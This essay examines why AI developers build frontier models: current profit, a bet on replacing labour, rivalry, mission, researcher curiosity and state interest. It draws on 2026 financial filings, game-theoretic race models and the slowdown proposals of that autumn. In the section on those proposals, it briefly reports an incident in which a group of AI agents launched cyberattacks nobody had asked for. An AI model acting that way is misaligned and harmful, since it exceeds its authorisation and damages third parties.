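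Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The operating loss was only $693 million, and the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. In all of 2025, the operating loss was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026).

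| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI adjusted operating result | no comparable figure | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Anthropic revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic adjusted operating result | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

The last row is Anthropic's revenue multiplied by the profit margins it reported. The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its sales through partners. OpenAI's figures come from journalists' reports of what it told investors, not from a public filing.

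Computing is the largest expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, which suggests that the figure then fell to about $1.70, if both sources count the same costs. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

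Anthropic's operating results fit the current-profit account well, but its commitments to suppliers fit less well. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion (70%) of that. This is six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or a little over two years' worth if revenue triples once more and then stops growing. An ordinary growing company might take that risk, so the contracts alone don't show that Anthropic is betting on replacing most labour.

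### Selling to businesses, agents and advertising

The choice of products is better evidence for the current-profit account. OpenAI became famous for a free chatbot, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that most of its revenue now comes from business customers (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus reports 11,900 business customers paying over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

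OpenAI has also put more effort into agents. It combined its coding tool, ChatGPT and a web browser in one app, which gives a personal agent much of what it needs to do errands for its user. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the company's faster growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and the push into agents. When cheaper Chinese models appeared, a company would cut prices whether it was seeking profit from current products or had to match its rivals to survive.

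Advertising shows how the need for revenue affects which capabilities get cheap. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". By August, the adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). If 500 million people use the chatbot without paying, that is $2 a year from each of them. At list prices, $2 buys about 4,000 short requests to GPT-6 Luna, or 11 a day, but only 200 to GPT-6 Sol. A company that relies on adverts therefore has a strong reason to make everyday conversation cheap, and much less reason to offer free users long research tasks.

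The current-profit account also explains why so much computing power goes to narrow systems. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs systems such as those that choose which posts and adverts people see. By outside estimates, Meta split its computing power roughly evenly between this work and frontier AI in mid-2025. Systems that rank adverts earn money every day without Meta's users having to buy anything from it.

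The profit motive is harder to see among Chinese developers, because several give away the weights of their best models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among their indirect sources of income. A free model can increase sales of the computing that runs it, so a developer that sells cloud services may still profit from releasing one. A developer without a cloud business gains less this way, and profit may not be its main reason for releasing models.

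### The labour-replacement bet

In 2019, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. He said the company had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. Brian Merchant, who recounts the exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that the promise of such a system took the place of a business plan and helped OpenAI raise money.

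*Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic planned to tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, nearly the size of the American economy. The figure reportedly covers all the work that AI models could do. One critic called it nonsense. Alex Brunicki, an investor, expected professionals to treat it as a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products.

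Falling AI prices also weaken the estimate. If AI did $30 trillion of work for a tenth of what people charge, customers would pay $3 trillion. At a 20% profit margin, developers together would earn $600 billion a year. That is still enormous, but it is 2% of the $30 trillion, and most of the benefit would go to the buyers.

Such large payoffs make the bet hard to refute. The chance of success that a bettor needs to break even is:

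break-even chance = outlay ÷ payoff

If a company spends $500 billion for a chance at $10 trillion, it breaks even on average when that chance is 5%. An investor who believes the chance is 10% expects to gain $500 billion on average. That investor still sees a 90% chance of losing the whole outlay, so a total loss wouldn't prove the decision was foolish. If costs double, a defender of the spending can raise the estimated chance to 10% or the estimated payoff to $20 trillion. Nobody can observe either number in advance, so almost any loss can be defended as a rational bet.

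The bet is harder to justify after accounting for delay and competition. If the $10 trillion arrives in ten years and investors want a 10% annual return, it is worth $3.9 trillion today, and the chance of success needed to break even rises to 13%. If rivals also take half the payoff, the required chance rises to 26%. Competition matters because models at the frontier tend to lose half their market share within a few months.

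The extra spending also has to raise the company's chance of earning the $10 trillion. Suppose that chance is 4% without the extra $500 billion and 5% with it. The added percentage point is worth $100 billion, so the company should expect to lose $400 billion on the spending. Counting the full 5% as the result of the spending would make it appear to break even, because 5% of $10 trillion is $500 billion.

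### What would count against the bet

Revenue growth is one test of whether AI will transform the economy. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye argue that growth must either slow within that time or come with a transformation of the economy, but they don't forecast that the tripling will continue. If growth slowed to the usual pace of a large technology company, that would suggest that AI is a valuable industry of a familiar kind.

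In the latest figures, quarterly growth in combined revenue slowed from 76% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But 47% a quarter is still a 4.7-fold annual rate, and it's too early to call the slowdown lasting. You and Bye also suggest that the 2026 surge may have come from coding agents becoming good enough to use, in which case it could fade once most programmers have them.

A test like this works only if the investor says beforehand what each result would mean. Suppose an investor starts with a 5% chance that AI will replace labour on a huge scale, and thinks revenue has an 80% chance of tripling next year if it will and a 30% chance if it won't. The 5% should rise to about 12% if revenue triples and fall to 1.5% if it doesn't. At 1.5%, the chance of a $10 trillion payoff is worth about $150 billion, so an investor who still puts in $500 billion is no longer following the original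 reasoning.

It would also help to know which budgets customers use to pay for AI and how developers respond to weak sales. If firms pay for AI from their existing software budgets while their wage bills keep growing as before, AI is competing more with other software than with workers. A developer that cuts long-term research whenever sales disappoint, but keeps its profitable products, is acting on current profit even if its chief executive talks about replacing all labour.

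Physical investment could provide evidence for the bet. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The leading developers have increased their computing partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which can't continue indefinitely. Once their share stops growing, increasing their computing fourfold each year would require total spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Companies that committed to such spending before seeing that growth would be risking their own money on the bet.

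### How strong market selection is

Competition can favor developers that pursue profit even when no firm fails. Suppose two developers start at the same size. One takes every profitable opportunity and triples in size each year, while the other turns some down and only doubles. After five years, the slower one has 12% of their combined business. It may be large, and sincere in its reasons for turning opportunities down, but it has little influence on what most customers can buy.

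OpenAI's history fits this pattern. It started in 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it now sells business software and advertising. Merchant doubts that market pressure explains the change and argues that the founders had business goals from the start, including slowing Google down. Both explanations fit OpenAI's conduct in 2026, so that conduct isn't evidence for one over the other.

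Anthropic describes similar pressure. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company raising money has good reason to say so, but even a mistaken belief would influence its choices.

Easy financing weakens the market's selection for profitable firms. OpenAI can lose $10.9 billion in a quarter and keep operating because investors expect later profits. Google and Meta can pay for AI with income from their other businesses. As long as the money lasts, the firms that can raise it survive, and they may not be the firms that earn the best return. Spare cash is shrinking at the largest technology companies. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations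 in the third quarter of 2026.

A costly decision by one company would be a useful test of selection, but such decisions are hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, Altman said OpenAI had paused some training until it could meet its safety and security standards. Sceptics suggested that the company wanted to reduce its losses before selling shares. The pause would show that selection leaves companies some room for other goals only if OpenAI gave up revenue for safety and still kept its customers, rather than mainly saving money.

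### Whether profit favours replacing workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that the most profitable uses of AI may not be the most valuable to society. They argue that markets put too much effort into AI that takes over workers' tasks and too little into AI that creates new tasks for people. For example, software that shows a teacher how each pupil learns could make more individual teaching possible, which would need more teachers.

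Part of their case concerns the price of labour. Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs a firm $30, including taxes, and the worker's next-best job would produce $20 of value an hour. The gap may exist because of payroll taxes, or because good jobs pay more than others. The firm gains from any AI that does the work for less than $30, but society gains only if the AI costs less than $20:

| Cost of AI for an hour's work | Firm's saving | Gain to society |
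|---|---|---|
| $25 | $5 | −$5 |
| $10 | $20 | $10 |
| $2.50 | $27.50 | $17.50 |

In the first row, the firm automates the job and society is worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technology that is only slightly better than the workers it replaces. Tax can widen the gap between the firm's interest and society's. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera, estimates that the United States taxed labour at about 25% and capital at about 10% in the 2010s.

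Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that developers don't collect all the benefits of creating new kinds of work. A school that bought the teaching software would see little of the gain in its budget, because most of it would go to pupils years later. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that researchers tend to follow whichever approach is already ahead.

The table also suggests that cheaper AI eases the concern about waste, because so-so automation is a problem near the break-even point and falling prices move many tasks well past it. When AI costs $2.50 an hour, replacing the worker benefits society as a whole. Cheaper AI does less to address the concern about who gains. The worker still loses $10 an hour by moving to the next-best job, if the gap was all pay, and loses more if there is no such job.

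Another reply is that replacing one person's skill can create opportunities for someone else. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the example of taxi driving in *Do we want less automation?* (2023). Navigation software took over a skill that London's drivers had spent years learning, which removed the experienced drivers' advantage but let many more people drive for a living.

General models complicate the argument further, because the buyer often decides whether AI replaces a worker or helps one. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer service agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, and novices resolved 34% more. The firm paid for the tool because it made workers more productive, so the profit motive can also lead firms to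 buy AI that helps workers. The same improvement could later let the firm employ fewer people, but the study did not measure the long-term effect on the number of jobs.

It is also hard for a government to steer AI by funding some models and discouraging others, because buyers can use the same model to help workers or to replace them. Taxing labour and capital at more similar rates would avoid this problem, because officials wouldn't have to judge which technologies help workers.

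## Rivalry, belief and state interest as motives

Besides seeking profit, developers may build AI because they expect their rivals to, because they believe in a mission, or because researchers enjoy the work and the standing it brings. Governments may want AI for military strength, prestige and independence from foreign suppliers. Profit doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, or why the US government stops American chip makers from selling to willing customers in China. Motives other than profit affect what AI costs because some of them lead developers and governments to fund a capability long before any customer pays for it.

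### Rivalry between developers

The rivalry explanation is that each developer continues because it expects the others to continue even if it stops. Many people who build the systems hold this view. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

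Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

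If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford only this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader took more care, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. In the model, extra teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can better information about capabilities, because a team that knows the exact size of the gap also knows how much safety it has to give up to win.

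This model assumes that the teams want to race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when racing is in a country's interest. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a careful pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. A careful country facing a faster rival comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either country hurries, both bear an expected loss *c* from possible disasters.

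Hurrying while the other country is careful pays when:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first country and 20 to the second, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a faster one. The left side is then 16. The table gives the payoffs for one shared cost below 16 and one above it.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
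|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One careful, one fast | careful 34, fast 66 | careful 14, fast 46 |
| Both fast | 50 each | 30 each |

When the shared loss is 10, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both end up with 50, although they could have had 60 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is 30, neither country gains by being the first to hurry, so careful development can last. But a race can last too, because a country that slowed down alone would fall from 30 to 14. Each country therefore needs some way to check that the other is being careful.

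The result depends on the strong assumptions that exactly one country gets AGI, each country chooses once without seeing the other's choice, both agree about the risks and rewards, and governments control their companies. The model also assumes that a second country that hurries adds no risk. If it added more than 16 to the shared cost in the example, staying careful would be the better reply even to a rival that hurries.

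For companies, the most important assumption is that first place is worth much more than second. So far, coming second has paid well. Open-weight developers match new models within months, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting years later. If second place were worth 80 in the example instead of 20, the left side would fall from 16 to 4, and a shared cost of 10 would no longer produce a prisoner's dilemma. The case for racing therefore depends on believing that AGI will give its first owner a more lasting advantage than any model has yet.

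Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning income from ordinary AI while they wait. That income matters more when AGI seems far off, and it can discourage restraint because a company that slows down alone usually loses sales. But if racing forces every company into heavy spending and price wars, they may all earn more by agreeing to hold back, and the threat of another race can keep them to the agreement.

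A developer that wants to go fast for other reasons can also conveniently point to its rivals as justification. Leading developers create some of the competitive pressure themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Belief and mission

OpenAI's founders wanted to build general AI years before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI lab. The email, which Merchant quotes, combines a mission with rivalry. Altman thought that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

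Amodei explains at greater length why Anthropic builds frontier models. He began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for disease. He came to believe that how risky AI is depends on how people build it, so a careful company could lower the risk for everyone. It could publish its safety methods and press rivals to match its standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

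Merchant argues that talk of AGI helps companies raise money, recruit staff, sell products and gain influence. In November 2015, Musk suggested aiming OpenAI's launch announcement at the general public and linking to a more detailed version for recruits. He saw value in having people "root for us to succeed". An earlier example is John McCarthy, who said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study.

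This evidence shows that the founders thought about publicity, but people can believe a story and also use it to raise money. Private messages are usually better evidence of belief than press releases, but Altman's email is an imperfect example because he was trying to win over Musk, who had publicly called AI the "biggest existential threat" the year before. The founders' later wealth doesn't settle what motivated them either. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in court that his stake might be worth more than $20 billion, but he had no such stake when he helped to found OpenAI, which began as a non-profit.

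Anthropic faced a similar accusation as it prepared to sell shares. On November 18, 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including both people who want to stop frontier development and people who want it to go faster.

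Someone who sincerely thought a careful developer should lead would also warn about a race while taking part in it, so doing both is weak evidence of insincerity. The charges about pledges and lobbying are more informative, because they concern choices where the mission and the company's commercial interests may conflict. The statement gives no details of either charge.

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is evidence on the other side. According to Axios, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Current profit alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic risked losing a large customer, although its stand may have appealed to other customers and to recruits. The dispute is also evidence against the Race to the Top, because rivals accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused.

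### Curiosity and status among researchers

AI research was mostly an academic field until recently, and many people entered it because they wanted to understand intelligence. Direct evidence of their motives is limited. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when they expect new capabilities and how worried they are about them, not why they do the work.

A few researchers have openly said that they are drawn to discovery itself. In 2015, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he did his research if he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", The New Yorker reported. Others emphasise the uses of their discoveries. Axios describes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as more interested in curing diseases and advancing science than in dominating the technology.

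There is better evidence from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of young biologists received. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work tended to offer lower pay, which suggests that scientists will give up income for freedom and recognition. However, leading AI companies have stopped publishing most of their methods and still hire the people they want. Either AI researchers care less about publishing, or high pay and access to huge amounts of computing power make up for not being able to publish.

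Curiosity can explain why people join a laboratory and which ideas they try, but not who pays for the chips. A researcher who wants to try a billion-dollar experiment needs a funder with enough money and a reason to spend it.

### Military power, prestige and independence

Governments can value a capability that no customer would pay for. Suppose a country can rent computing from a foreign company for €100 million a year or run its own for €130 million. A business would rent, but a government that expects to lose €1 billion if the supplier cuts it off should pay the extra €30 million when the chance of a cutoff is above 3% a year.

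American export controls cost American companies money, which is good evidence that the government is pursuing state interests and not only those companies' current profits. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly on military grounds. Abraham and colleagues note that successive administrations have used trade and industrial policy both to promote innovation at home and to keep important technology from strategic competitors.

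Europe and China both want to depend less on foreign technology. In 2025, the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has put large sums into domestic chip making. American export controls have given it more reason to do so.

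State interest explains the leading American developers less well. Private investors paid for most of their growth, and OpenAI began long before governments treated AI as a contest between great powers. The European plan's €20 billion, spread over several years, is only about 2% of what the world was spending each year on AI chips and data centres by 2026. So far, governments have influenced who can buy AI, and on what terms, more than whether companies build it.

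### Cases where the accounts predict different behaviour

Most of what developers do fits several motives at once. The table compares the five accounts on four kinds of decision where they differ.

| Motive | Publish weights for free | Withhold a profitable model | Build general AI before there is demand | Agree to slow down together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | if it helps sell something else | only if release would cost more than it earns | only as a long-term bet | if it saves money or holds back competitors |
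| Rivalry | followers do, leaders don't | only with a safe lead | if a rival might get there first | if everyone can check that the others comply |
| Belief and mission | depends on the developer's view of openness | if release seems dangerous | yes | if safety work needs time to catch up |
| Curiosity and status | yes | rarely | yes, because it is a hard problem | rarely |
| State interest | if it spreads the country's technology | if an enemy could use it | if it has military value | only if foreign rivals slow down too |

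Rivalry helps explain why some developers publish their models' weights and others don't. In 2015, Altman said OpenAI's work would be "open source and usable by everyone", according to Merchant. Once OpenAI led the field and had a product to sell, it kept its best models' weights private. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out technical details. Chinese developers that were still catching up published their weights, which can win them users and limit what the leaders can charge. Profit explains publishing weights less well, except for developers that also sell cloud computing.

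OpenAI's founders chose to build general AI before there was demand for it, when Google and Meta were already making money from narrow systems that rank search results and adverts. This is evidence against current profit as their motive. Belief, curiosity, fear of Google and a long-term bet on replacing labour all explain the choice, but state interest doesn't.

### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development. Amodei's two main concerns were that AI was speeding up its own development and that, in a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a group of agents had launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and holding talks with authoritarian governments.

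Other leaders quickly supported him. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Musk, whose company sells data centre capacity to Anthropic, also endorsed the call. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had backed a slower pace. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing the company's safety work.

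The order of Amodei's steps is what we would expect from the rivalry account. Anthropic committed to evaluators on its own, which slows it only slightly, but made the larger limits depend on agreement with others. Evaluators inside each company would also provide the checking that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. Amodei considers a limit on AI that improves itself harder to negotiate than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

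But a joint slowdown can also increase profits. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year to keep up with the other. If both cut that to $25 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $25 billion. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic's policy chief asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, to test frontier models, and to have the power to stop unsafe ones. Those measures might reduce risk and would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

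The American government's response fits the state-interest account. ABC News reports that President Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and that the White House didn't want to lose its lead over China. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

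Steps a company takes alone are better evidence of its motives, because it can't count on its rivals to do the same. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

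Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). At that speed, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's rate. Anthropic should lose less than that, because it can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

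Investors seemed to like the news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the day's rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $8 billion, and the company kept selling its existing models. The delay may therefore have been good for shareholders, which would fit the profit account. Other news may also have moved the price, including unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei couldn't have been sure beforehand how investors would react.

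Anthropic's limit on self-improvement is much weaker than the one it wants in law. Amodei proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might lead to dangerous capabilities. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

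The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is consistent with a company that cares about the risk but also fears falling behind. If Anthropic cared only about current profit, it would have little reason to wait, unless it expected the announcement to earn more than the wait cost. It might adopt the longer wait even without other companies if it cared only about its mission and thought that wait necessary. Amodei argues that a company that falls behind has less influence over the others. This is a coherent reason for a short wait, but it would also justify almost any compromise that keeps Anthropic near the front.

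### How the motives affect prices

Developers in a race pay for new capabilities before customers are willing to. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a new model and customers eventually pay back $6 billion. Investors who hoped the company would win the race cover the other $4 billion. The company and its rivals can then use what they learned, and the chips they bought, to make smaller models. A shop that uses one of these models to sort its email pays to run it and perhaps a little towards its development, but does not pay for the $4 billion loss.

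The race also influences which ordinary tools improve. Developers who want AI to speed up AI research need it to be good at programming and mathematics, even when customers would rather have better bookkeeping tools. Programmers then get cheap, capable tools partly because the developers wanted them for their own work. But the race makes chips scarcer, so it can raise the cost of serving customers today while producing methods that lower it later.

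A slowdown would probably delay some price falls, because most savings reach buyers through new models. At Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year, the price of a given capability falls by about 26% in six weeks. If every developer stopped for six weeks and then continued at the old rate, buyers would pay about 34% more at any later date than without the pause. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, they would pay only about 6% more. A delay at Anthropic alone should matter much less, since customers can buy from its rivals. But some of the staff Anthropic moved to safety work came from its inference team, so its own running costs may also fall more slowly.

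State interest can raise or lower prices. A country that builds its own computing centres for security may pay more than it would to rent abroad. Export controls make advanced computing more expensive for Chinese developers, which gives them a stronger reason to find methods that need less of it. When those developers publish their models' weights, buyers in other countries benefit from the savings too.
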